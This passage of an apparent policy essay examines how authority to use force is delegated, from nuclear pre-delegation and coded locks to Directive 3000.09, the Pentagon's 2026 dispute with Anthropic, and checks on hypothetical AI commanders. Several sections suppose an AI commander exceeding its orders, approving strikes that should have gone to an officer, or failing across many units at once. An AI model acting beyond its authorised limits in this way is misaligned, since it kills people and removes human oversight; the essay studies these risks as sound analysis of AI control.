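The new instructions allowed a limited response against the country responsible and called for a conventional reply to a conventional attack. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, called the old arrangement "dangerous." All the Joint Chiefs supported the change, which suggests that by 1968 senior officers shared some of the civilians' caution. But the change also gave commanders more choice about how to respond, so they did not have to give up much. Burr connects the change to the growth of the Soviet arsenal, since an automatic all-out attack made less sense once the Soviet Union could retaliate on a huge scale.

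In 1976 the government reportedly planned to withdraw at least some of the authority. The public record is thin after Johnson's presidency and does not show whether Richard Nixon kept Johnson's version. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, said in 1977 that he had heard Nixon renewed the authority with changes, according to NZPA's *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*. Ellsberg also said that some officers as junior as major had held it, far below any level in the declassified instructions. If Ellsberg was right, practice in the field was much looser than Eisenhower intended.

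Parts of the Eisenhower instructions were still secret when the National Security Archive published them in 2001, apparently because they related to current war plans. General Kehler said that the country gave up pre-delegation, but in 2012 Burr found nothing on the public record to settle whether any of it survived.

### Why pre-delegation and coded locks conflict

A coded lock works only if someone else holds the code, but leaders pre-delegate authority for emergencies in which that person may be dead or out of contact. A commander with pre-delegated authority must therefore already have the codes or be able to do without them, and must be able to send launch orders that crews will accept as genuine. Feaver and Geers point out that the commander can then make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone further down the chain. The lock still stops a thief or a rogue crew, but only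 the commander's own integrity prevents unauthorized use by the commander.

Feaver and Geers nonetheless think pre-delegation was better than the alternatives. Officials in the legal line of succession may also be dead, and most know little about nuclear war plans. Passing command automatically to the next general would be legally doubtful, and if communications failed and came back, two people might both believe they were in charge. Communications that could survive any attack would be very expensive to build, while pre-delegation costs almost nothing. It also lets a president set the terms in advance. The president could take back control once communications return, though this would be difficult in a fast-moving war.

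Britain found another way to deal with a dead or unreachable leader. The prime minister handwrites a letter to each submarine commander, who keeps it in a safe and opens it only if there is a nuclear war. The letter tells the commander what to do, but this arrangement works only if the submarine can fire without a code from London.

An AI commander that had to keep fighting after losing contact with headquarters would raise the same problem. A lock that needed a code from headquarters would stop it from fighting, but without the lock, headquarters would have to trust it.

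States such as Russia, which hand over control early in a crisis, try to escape the conflict between preventing unauthorized use and keeping weapons usable by relying on locks only in peacetime. Arceneaux calls this "conditional control". The military removes or bypasses any locks when it readies the weapons, so they offer no protection in a crisis, when leaders and commanders are most likely to misread what the enemy is doing.

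### What makes leaders delegate

Feaver proposed in 1992 that states fall along a spectrum. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the ability to use nuclear weapons in their own hands. Under delegative control, they pass it down to military commanders. (Arceneaux's later scheme asks when leaders pass it down, whereas Feaver's asked only whether they do.)

Feaver predicted that leaders would delegate more control when they needed the arsenal ready for immediate use. This "time-urgency" depends on how likely war seems, how easily an enemy could destroy the weapons or the command system, and what the arsenal is for. He also predicted that they would delegate more when relations with the military were stable, meaning that the armed forces were strong and fairly independent but stayed out of politics. Leaders with reason to fear a coup would keep tighter control.

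Feaver made both predictions before India and Pakistan became openly nuclear-armed in 1998. Arceneaux (2015) tested them on the two countries in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*. India has had no attempted coup since independence, so Feaver's theory implies that its leaders should delegate control of the weapons. But Indian civilians kept custody of the warheads, stored them apart from the missiles and aircraft, and fitted locks that needed two codes at once. Pakistan has had several coups, so the theory implies tight control, yet its army could assemble the weapons quickly, used few locks, and reportedly gave field commanders authority to fire in a crisis. Pakistani officials had hesitated to accept American locks because they feared the devices would disable the arsenal.

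Arceneaux concluded that civil-military relations affect nuclear control in the opposite way from what Feaver had argued. When an army dominates politics, it can write the nuclear rules to suit itself. Time pressure explained little of the difference between India and Pakistan, because each had a stronger rival next door (China for India, and India for Pakistan) and could expect little warning of an attack.

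The finding about time pressure is open to doubt. Arceneaux measured time pressure mainly by national power and shared borders, but Feaver's definition also covers the purpose of the arsenal. Pakistan was adding short-range battlefield weapons, which have to be ready at short notice, whereas India's published doctrine was about retaliation. Pakistan was therefore probably under more time pressure than India by Feaver's definition. Arceneaux could reply that Pakistan's army chose those weapons because it had the political power to do so. Both explanations may be partly right, and two countries are too few to separate them.

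The United States under Eisenhower fits both of Feaver's predictions, since its officers stayed out of politics and its leaders feared a surprise attack. If time pressure loosens control, it should also do so in a fast conventional war. In Arceneaux's explanation, the outcome depends more on the army's political strength, and an army strong enough to take authority from civilians might well refuse to give it to a machine.

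### The cyber comparison

A 2017 chapter by Feaver and Geers is the closest published attempt to apply the lessons of nuclear pre-delegation to another kind of conflict. They saw nuclear and cyber attacks as similar in their speed, surprise and need for specialists.

A cyber attack may do its damage before a commander can work out what is happening. Feaver and Geers therefore suggested that the cyber equivalent of pre-delegation might be "automated authority to respond", with no human decision. They thought some automation was inevitable, and that leaders could easily approve it as long as it only defended networks. This part of their argument is the closest to AI command.

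Cyberattackers use software flaws that nobody else knows about, so leaders cannot list the likely attacks in advance. Feaver and Geers inferred that any authority granted in advance might have to be more flexible than it is for nuclear weapons. Few politicians understand the technical details, so they may do better to set goals before a crisis than to approve each step during one.

They also saw two differences that made them cautious. One is attribution, or finding out who attacked. A ballistic missile shows where it came from, but hackers can work through other people's computers in several countries. In 2008 someone got malicious code into both classified and unclassified networks at US Central Command. Investigators suspected a foreign intelligence agency but could not be sure which one. The Pentagon banned flash drives worldwide, a defense that, unlike retaliation, did not require knowing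 who was responsible.

Cyber and nuclear attacks also differ in impact. Leaders accepted the risks of nuclear pre-delegation because they feared losing the ability to answer a devastating attack. The effects of cyber attacks are often temporary and sometimes reversible, so leaders have less need to pre-delegate. Feaver and Geers concluded that leaders would grant authority for defense before offense, and that cyber commanders would find it harder to get advance authority than nuclear commanders had. Offensive operations often take months or years to prepare, so commanders usually have time to ask for permission.

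But limited harm also makes delegation less dangerous, as Feaver and Geers recognized. They expected cyber commanders to have much looser rules of engagement than nuclear commanders, and thought cyber authority was even more likely than nuclear authority to spread from defense to offense. They do not settle which effect is stronger. The same question arises for AI command of conventional forces, where a single mistake usually does less harm than a nuclear one but there is also less need to delegate in order to survive.

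In August 2018 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which delegated authority for offensive cyber operations within the Pentagon. PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations* reports that the memorandum let the Pentagon and Cyber Command, the military's organization for cyber operations, start operations without first getting White House approval. The law firm Wiley, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, describes the purpose as "agile" offensive operations.

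Feaver and Geers were right that defensive authority would be delegated before offensive authority, since network administrators could already block attacks on their own systems. But offensive authority followed about a year after their chapter appeared, and the wish to act faster was apparently enough to justify it, without a threat to the nation's survival. Delegation was less dangerous than it was for nuclear weapons but also less necessary, and at least in this case the lower danger seems to have mattered more. The decision was still contested, and the Biden administration later ordered a review of the memorandum.

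Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) explains that in August 2026 Trump opened this work to vetted contractors, who may operate against foreign criminal organizations under federal direction and oversight. Unlike Cyber Command, they need the government's express written approval before they carry out an operation meant to affect a target. The government gave its own officers more freedom than it gave newcomers doing similar work, and an AI commander would also be a newcomer at first.

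## How authority to use conventional force is delegated, to people and to machines

In conventional war, commanders delegate authority to use force to their subordinates and limit it with rules, which usually tighten as the likely harm to civilians or diplomacy grows. Armed forces therefore already accept a good deal of delegation, which counts against the prediction that they will refuse to delegate this authority to AI. But so far they have mostly delegated it to people, whom they can train, question and punish.

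### Mission command and rules of engagement

*Mission command* means telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to decide how. It grew out of the nineteenth-century Prussian army, whose generals had concluded that no distant headquarters could keep up with a battle. The US Army and most NATO forces now teach it. A battalion might receive orders to seize a bridge so that the rest of the division can cross a river. If the enemy blows up the bridge, the battalion's commander should look for another crossing without waiting for new orders, which the Army calls "disciplined initiative".

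Mission command makes it harder to say what counts as unauthorized use. In the earlier example, an AI commander sends aircraft across a boundary river to destroy enemy guns. A human officer who did the same might be relieved of command or decorated, depending on whether his superiors meant the river as a firm limit, perhaps to avoid provoking a neighbor, or just as a way to divide the work between two brigades. Officers work out what their superiors intend partly from shared training and from knowing them. An AI commander would have to infer this too, or work under much narrower orders than an officer in its place, which would sacrifice some of the speed that made it attractive.

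Rules of engagement set the firm limits. Under the standing American rules, a unit commander always has the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or a show of hostile intent, meaning an imminent threat of force. A senior authority can also declare an enemy force hostile, and troops may then attack its members on sight. Higher commanders can add restrictions, for instance on certain weapons or on pursuit across a border.

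Self-defense is the hardest of these permissions to limit, because it depends on judging another person's intent. In the earlier case of ships in a standoff, an AI commander that mistook approaching aircraft for an attack would be acting on this permission. A government could withhold it from a system that commands only unmanned vessels and risk losing hardware, but if sailors are aboard, they could die as a result.

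Air defense units have a simpler way to loosen or tighten control. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defense or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may also fire at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly, which endangers an unidentified airliner that would be safe under "weapons tight". Headquarters can change the setting for a whole region with one short message.

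Software could obey these settings at least as reliably as a crew, but the settings work only if a person or machine identifies the aircraft correctly. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down a British Tornado, killing both men aboard, and a US Navy F-18. The think tank CNAS (2017) attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot had classified it as a missile that homes in on radars, and that the Patriot crew fired in self-defense, which even "weapons hold" would have allowed.

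### One planned air strike

Suppose American planners want to bomb a warehouse in a town because it holds enemy rockets. In the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, a strike like this went through roughly these steps, although the details varied between campaigns.

Analysts first present their evidence that the building holds rockets. Intelligence officers and a military lawyer then check that the building is a lawful target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack. AI can already do some of the analysts' work, as it did in the 2026 war with Iran.

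Planners then check the location against the no-strike list, which includes hospitals, schools, mosques and embassies. A separate restricted list contains targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions, such as sparing a nearby water main. The warehouse is on neither list, but a clinic 200 meters away is on the no-strike list. If the enemy had put the rockets in the clinic, the clinic might have lost its legal protection, but a much more senior officer would have had to decide whether to strike it.

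Planners then estimate the harm to civilians, in more detail as the risk grows. They first check whether any civilian building lies within a standard distance of the aim point. If one does, they look for a less destructive way to attack, such as a smaller bomb, a fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground, or a different direction of approach. If civilians are still at risk, planners estimate the number of deaths from the size of the affected buildings and from tables of how many people such buildings usually hold by day and by night. In this example, the estimate might be 12 civilian deaths for a 2,000-pound bomb at noon and one for a 500-pound bomb at three in the morning.

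The estimate of civilian deaths helps determine who may approve a strike. When planners expected none, a colonel or a one-star general could often give approval. Decisions on strikes with higher estimates went to the general in charge of the campaign, and above a set number they went to the secretary of defense or the president. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, strikes that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed the approval of Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense. In July 2003, *The New York Times* reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved all of them. The rule made a civilian leader answer for these strikes. It doesn't seem to have stopped any, but it may have discouraged commanders from proposing others.

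Finally, the aircrew checks that the scene still matches the plan. If a bus has stopped outside the warehouse, either the crew or the controller guiding the attack can call it off. Many more people can stop a conventional strike than can order one. They can do so until the crew releases the bomb and, with some guided weapons, shortly afterward.

An AI commander could fit at the bottom of this system, with authority to approve only strikes expected to kill no civilians. But the same AI, or a similar one, would probably also estimate the civilian deaths. If it wrongly estimated that a strike would kill none, the AI commander could approve a strike that should have gone to an officer, and no officer would see it. The limit would work only if someone else made or checked the estimates, which takes time.

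Troops under fire cannot wait for all these steps. During the battle for Mosul in late 2016, the American command let officers near the front approve strikes that had previously gone through a headquarters in Baghdad. A lieutenant or captain may make the decision for small arms. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts showed the enemy was closing in, and the platoon's snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. Ramos authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

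Ramos had the authority to give that order, so this was a mistake rather than unauthorized use. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He now writes that AI "computes; it does not judge", and argues that machines should inform lethal decisions in close ground combat but never make them, though they may be suitable at high altitude or on the open ocean.

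But the people on that ridge misjudged what they saw despite their advantages, and Ramos accepts that an AI system comparing the reports might have caught the contradiction. The episode is better evidence for his point about responsibility, which would hold even with better software. The Army could question, retrain or remove Ramos, and his soldiers knew who had given the order.

### When presidents choose the targets

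Political leaders have sometimes kept control of conventional weapons almost as tightly as nuclear ones. From 1965 to 1968 President Johnson and a few advisers chose many of the targets in North Vietnam, often at Tuesday lunches in the White House. They barred most attacks in a strip along the Chinese border and around Hanoi and the port of Haiphong. Johnson feared that a stray or provocative strike would bring China or the Soviet Union into the war, as American advances had brought China into the Korean War in 1950. In South Vietnam, where the United States dropped far more bombs, commanders in the field chose most of the targets.

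General John Lavelle, who ran the air war from Saigon in 1971 and 1972, got around such limits. By then American aircraft were allowed to attack air defenses in North Vietnam only if those defenses fired on them or threatened them. Lavelle's crews bombed without waiting for that, and some filed false reports of enemy fire. A sergeant who had to help falsify the reports wrote to his senator. The Air Force removed Lavelle, who retired at a lower rank. White House tapes released decades later show that President Nixon had privately favored looser rules and approved some strikes of this kind, so people still disagree about how much of the bombing was unauthorized.

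*The New York Times* reported in 2012 that Barack Obama personally approved every drone strike in Yemen and Somalia, and the riskier ones in Pakistan. The usual weapon was the Hellfire missile, whose warhead weighs around 20 pounds. In Afghanistan, where the United States was openly at war, military commanders could approve strikes with the same missile. Donald Trump relaxed White House control over strikes outside war zones in 2017, Joe Biden tightened it, and Trump relaxed it again in 2025.

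In April 2017, American forces dropped a GBU-43, the largest conventional bomb the United States had ever used in combat, on tunnels held by the local branch of Islamic State in eastern Afghanistan. General John Nicholson, the American commander in Afghanistan, approved the strike under authority he already had. When reporters asked President Trump whether he had authorized it, he said he had given the military "total authorization".

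Political risk explains who made these decisions better than explosive power does. Presidents approved strikes with small missiles, while a general approved the largest bomb, the GBU-43. A bomb near the Chinese border might have brought in a new enemy, and a missile in Yemen hit a country the United States was not at war with. The GBU-43 fell in a remote valley in a war that was 15 years old. Fear of a wider war also helps explain why Eisenhower delegated nuclear air defense most freely.

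Explosive power still matters indirectly, because a bigger bomb puts more civilian buildings at risk, which can mean that someone more senior has to decide. The decision also depends on the president. Trump generally delegated more than Obama, and might have let a general drop a large bomb in a more sensitive place. These few cases are also famous ones, so they aren't a fair sample.

If political risk is the main concern, governments will be most reluctant to use an AI commander in a crisis or near the border of a country that is not yet fighting. They will have less reason to refuse one in a declared war, where they already let colonels decide. When leaders keep tight control of conventional force, they restrict human generals as well as machines.

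### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on delegating force to machines is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that a person can override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the particular targets, or group of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific formation of enemy tanks qualifies as such a group, but "any tank of this model" does not.

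The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. They must finish their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if they cannot, they must stop or request operator input. Operators must have clear ways to switch functions on and off, and the hardware and software need protection against tampering.

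Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before full development begins, and again before troops receive them. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the undersecretary for research in the first decision and the undersecretary for acquisition in the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

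Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire at objects such as missiles rather than at people. The exemption for defensive systems reflects time pressure, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile.

These rules share some features with nuclear control, including protection against tampering and decisions by senior civilians. The big difference is that senior officials approve a type of weapon in advance, whereas the president has to authorize each use of nuclear weapons. Once a type is approved, a commander can use it under ordinary rules of engagement without a code or further permission from Washington.

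The two sets of rules also treat risk differently. The Pentagon's 2013 nuclear directive requires officials to minimize the possibility of unauthorized use. Directive 3000.09 defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never attacking. Nuclear safety has operational limits too, but the conventional directive includes the "always" side of the dilemma in its definition of minimizing failures.

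### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open

Suppose an officer sends a group of armed drones into an empty stretch of desert for eight hours, with orders to destroy any enemy tank they find. The officer has used judgment about the place, the time and the type of target, but will never see the individual tanks. The directive might allow this if the three officials had approved the drones. It doesn't require a human to approve each attack (a human "in the loop"), and it doesn't always require a human who could stop one (a human "on the loop"). Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

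Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticizes the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from 2012 and missing a chance to clarify it. CNAS (2023) points out that changing the phrase would have been very significant, because it has been central to the American position in talks at the United Nations.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the phrase open. A ship's crew under missile attack can't exercise the same kind of judgment as someone planning a strike on a city, so a single fixed rule would probably be too strict for the crew and too loose for the planner. But if the phrase stays open, people outside the Pentagon need to see how officials apply it, and they mostly cannot. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had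 gone through the review. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that the directive also does not bind the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad.

The directive leaves a larger gap for AI commanders, which may need approval only when the weapons under them have no human crew. It does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and software that plans a battle and issues orders may not count as one. If the software orders a human tank crew to attack a village, the tank is not an autonomous weapon, because the crew operates it, and the software that chose the village might not need the review. If the software instead picks targets for unmanned aircraft, no operator has selected the targets, since the directive defines an operator as a person. The aircraft and the software together would then fit the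 definition of an autonomous weapon system fairly well.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the whole software-run sequence, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would bring an AI commander under the directive, but the directive's tests suit a device with a limited job better than a system that runs a campaign. It is fairly clear how to test whether a missile stays within an area, but much less clear how to test whether an AI commander will respect the purpose of an order in a future war.

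In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline. As of early December it is unclear whether an update has taken effect, so the 2023 text is the latest that can be described with confidence.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the pace of the Pentagon's plan to revise its autonomous weapons policy. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned of risks to American troops and allies and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if a revision shortened testing or weakened commanders' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes officials hurrying to meet the deadline.

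Congress, which pushed for coded locks on nuclear weapons in Europe, may write some of the limits itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill on June 10, five days after Trump's order. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that people be able to supervise autonomous systems, stop them and take manual control, and that the systems record how they chose targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

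The draft would ban AI outright only from the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. For conventional weapons, it would combine human supervision with a call to "maximize uses" of AI. The committee therefore treats the two kinds of force differently, much as the objection that nuclear weapons are unique would suggest. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that the systems work, although the administration had asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

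### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Some limits on military AI have come from the companies that make it. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which already supplied its Claude models to the military, would not remove two restrictions from its contract that barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

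The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage or spy on American systems. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Anthropic went to court. The Arms Control Association calls the Pentagon's actions in February and March "unprecedented" coercion of a prominent American technology firm.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the best AI models were not yet reliable enough to operate weapons without people, but he did not oppose such weapons permanently and said they might one day prove critical to national defense. The company supported most other military uses, including intelligence analysis and planning. It argued that a supplier that knows how its product fails should be able to refuse to sell it for uses in which a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians.

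The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without any human involvement. It objected to a company setting the terms. Elected leaders and the officers under them, not vendors, answer for military operations. Commanders also cannot rely on a tool in their plans if its maker might decide mid-war that a mission breaks the contract.

Feaver and Geers describe a demand for civilian control of nuclear weapons. Applied to force in general, that demand supports the Pentagon's position on who should decide. The civilians who once had custody of the atomic bombs answered to the president, whereas nobody elected Anthropic. But under the Pentagon's position, the law and the Pentagon's own policy must set the limits, and Directive 3000.09 does not ban fully autonomous weapons. A few months later, the government began rewriting the directive.

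Anthropic and the Pentagon may also have meant different things by the same words. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, attributes part of the problem to the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". If an officer launches a drone that then hunts for tanks by itself, Anthropic might call it "fully autonomous" while the Pentagon might still consider a human involved.

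The dispute is some evidence that the Pentagon wants to keep the option of AI command open. It said it did not want weapons without human involvement, yet it went to great lengths to avoid a contract that ruled them out. The dispute is weaker evidence that the Pentagon plans to use the option, because it might have fought just as hard over a restriction it never expected to matter, to stop other vendors from asking for their own.

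### The June 2026 order and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced AI models quickly and to buy from several vendors. They must also ensure that no company or enemy can block, disable or secretly change an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

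The order treats a vendor's ability to switch off its product mainly as a threat to readiness. Pakistani officials had the same worry about American locks on their nuclear weapons. But an outside party's ability to shut a system down is also a form of negative control. The order removes that control without creating a comparable outside check, leaving the government's own chain of command to restrain AI systems.

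Some of the order's language favors human control of that chain of command. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct them as needed. It also defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals" who exercise authority, which, read literally, excludes AI systems. But the definition does not prevent a human general from formally keeping command while accepting whatever the software proposes. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes the order's assurances on civil liberties and privacy as "lip service".

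On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programs. Peniston (2026) writes in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that it would be the 12th combatant command. Combatant commands, such as Strategic Command, are the top-level headquarters that direct American forces. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up its own component of the new command.

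The Pentagon's plan for an autonomous warfare command had grown since the spring, when it was for a smaller command under an existing one. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) puts the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request for drones and counter-drone defenses at close to $74 billion.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo set the timetable for the command. The project's leaders were to send guidance to the armed forces by December 4, 2026, and consult Congress about the command's powers by December 31. They are to send Trump their choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and the command should begin limited operations by October 1. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers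 he already has if Congress does not act.

A four-star officer would lead the command, and its approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned weapons. Despite its name, it is not a plan for AI commanders. But those weapons could make AI command more tempting, because a human staff can direct only so many of them at once. The command's leaders would also have a professional interest in showing that autonomous forces work. Strategic Air Command was a similar advocate for nuclear weapons, but civilians initially had custody of them.

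## How much harm one unauthorized act can do

An army with thousands of cheap drones could reasonably decide not to lock them the way it locks nuclear weapons. Commanders have much more reason to accept a safeguard that sometimes blocks an authorized attack when an unauthorized one might destroy a city than when it would probably kill a handful of people. On this view, negative control is justified only when a single act can be catastrophic, so an AI commander of conventional forces would seldom need much of it.

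Official nuclear policy rests on similar reasoning. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2009), an order to the agency that builds American warheads, requires special safety, security and control for all nuclear explosives because of the "potentially unacceptable consequences" of an accident or unauthorized act.

### Deaths per weapon and per decision

On August 6, 1945, one plane dropped one bomb on Hiroshima. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study of the air war, estimated that the bomb killed 60,000 to 70,000 people. Scientists who reexamined the evidence in the 1970s put the figure at about 140,000. Wellerstein (2020), in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, explains that the later estimate includes people the early ones missed, such as commuters and Korean forced laborers, and sees no good reason to average the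 two estimates. The Survey calculated that doing the same damage with ordinary bombs would have required 220 B-29 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of them.

Conventional bombs had already killed as many people in one night. On March 10, 1945, 279 B-29s dropped 1,665 tons of incendiaries on Tokyo in less than three hours and killed more than 100,000 people, according to *Saotome Katsumoto and the Firebombing of Tokyo* (Sams, 2015). That is about 360 deaths per bomber. But the Air Force could not count on such a result. *Perdition*, an article on a raid about five weeks later, reports that a larger force dropped more bombs on the city and killed 2,459 people. That is fewer than eight deaths per bomber.

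Over the whole campaign, conventional bombing did more harm than the atomic bombs. The Survey estimated that nine months of air attack killed about 330,000 Japanese civilians, and it attributed about 100,000 deaths to the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In a footnote in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005) writes that nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive "per pound or per weapon" but need not do more harm in total than conventional bombardment.

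For unauthorized use by people, harm per weapon matters most. A rogue crew with one atomic bomb could have destroyed a city, whereas burning Tokyo required the cooperation of about 3,000 airmen. That need for cooperation was a kind of negative control, although nobody designed it as one.

An AI commander of several hundred unmanned aircraft would use ordinary weapons, but a single bad decision could send all of them without anyone else's cooperation. Comparing one bomb with another therefore understates the harm it could do. It would be better to compare what one decision-maker can do before someone else has to agree.

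A single strike does far less harm. In October 2023, 276 air strikes that harmed civilians in Gaza killed about ten civilians each on average, according to figures from the research group Action on Armed Violence, carried by ReliefWeb. The group warns that English-language media may miss less deadly strikes as a conflict grows, so the true average may be lower. Some strikes kill many more people. Hiru News reports that the American military has acknowledged killing 80 civilians at the port of Ras Isa in Yemen on April 17, 2025. These attacks give a rough idea of what one misdirected strike might do, though they don't show how often anyone exceeds their authority.

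### When a check is worth its cost

The argument about cost can be written as a simple rule. Let L be the number of deaths from one unauthorized act, and let M be the number of deaths that follow if a check blocks an act that was needed. Over any given period, the check is worth having if:

(fall in the chance of unauthorized use) × L > (rise in the chance of blocking a needed act) × M

Suppose, for illustration, that a check cuts the chance of unauthorized use from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, a fall of 0.000099. It also raises the chance of blocking a needed act from zero to 1 in 100.

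If an unauthorized act would kill 100,000 people, the check prevents 9.9 deaths on average (0.000099 × 100,000). It also causes 0.01 × M deaths on average, so it saves lives overall as long as M is below 990. If an unauthorized act would kill only ten people, the check prevents about 0.001 deaths on average and saves lives overall only if M is below about 0.1. In that case, the check does more harm than good if a blocked attack has even a one-in-five chance of leading to one soldier's death.

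This is a strong argument against putting nuclear-style locks on every conventional unit. Blocked attacks in a conventional war can easily get people killed, for instance if a battery cannot fire on artillery that is shelling its own side. But smaller harms can also justify a check if they would happen often enough without it. If a check cut the chance of an unauthorized strike from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, with L still at ten, it would do more good than harm as long as M was below about ten. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often an AI commander would exceed its orders in a real war.

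M can also be very large in nuclear war. If an enemy believed that American locks would prevent a response, it might attack, and millions could die. With M at ten million, the check in the first example would cause an average of 100,000 deaths while preventing about ten. The United States fitted thousands of such locks, although under the rule nobody should fit one.

Part of the explanation is that armed forces almost never need to use a nuclear weapon. If the need has a 1-in-1,000 chance of arising in a given year, and the lock would then fail to open 1 time in 100, the yearly chance of blocking a needed act is 1 in 100,000. With the other numbers unchanged, the check is worth having until M reaches 990,000. Conventional units at war need to fire every day, so rarity of need does not lower their chance of being blocked.

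When a country has many missiles, locking each one also risks only a small loss to prevent a large one. If a lock disables one missile out of several hundred, the rest can still fire, and the enemy has little reason to feel safer. But a single unauthorized launch does its full damage however many other missiles stay in their silos.

This stops being true if all the locks fail together, perhaps because the only people with the codes are dead. Then M is the loss of the whole arsenal's ability to respond. The Navy's objection to codes for submarines and Eisenhower's pre-delegation both make more sense as answers to that danger than to one faulty lock.

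### One fault in many units

The same problem appears on the "never" side once many units run the same software. Here, a *common-mode failure* means one fault that makes many units fail in the same way at the same time. Engineers often distinguish the cause of a shared failure from its form. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow 2012), a briefing by the chairman of the Army's fuze safety board, uses "common cause" for several parts failing because of a single cause, and "common mode" for several parts failing in the same way, whatever the cause. Copies of one AI model could all fail in the same way because of a single cause.

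Suppose, again for illustration, that an army has 1,000 units under AI command, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per day of an error that kills ten people. On average, one unit makes an error each day and ten people die. If the errors are independent, no unit makes an error on about 37% of days. The chance that ten or more units make errors on the same day, killing at least 100 people, is only about 1 in 9 million.

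Now suppose the errors come from one shared fault, so that either every unit goes wrong or none does. The average is still ten deaths a day, but nobody dies on 999 days out of 1,000, and 10,000 people die on the remaining day. Over a year of war, the chance of at least one such day is about 31%.

An army could easily misjudge whether its force had a shared fault or independent errors. A force with a shared fault would probably look safer for months, because it would have no incidents. Its commanders might then relax their checks even though they had learned almost nothing about the danger.

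The example assumes that the fault affects every unit on the same day, and real faults would usually affect fewer. A model that mistakes a certain type of ambulance for a rocket launcher will do no harm in units that never encounter that ambulance. Some units will have no one within range, and officers may stop the rest after the first reports. If the fault affected only 100 of the units, it would kill 1,000 people, which is far more than an ordinary strike kills but far fewer than the Hiroshima bomb killed.

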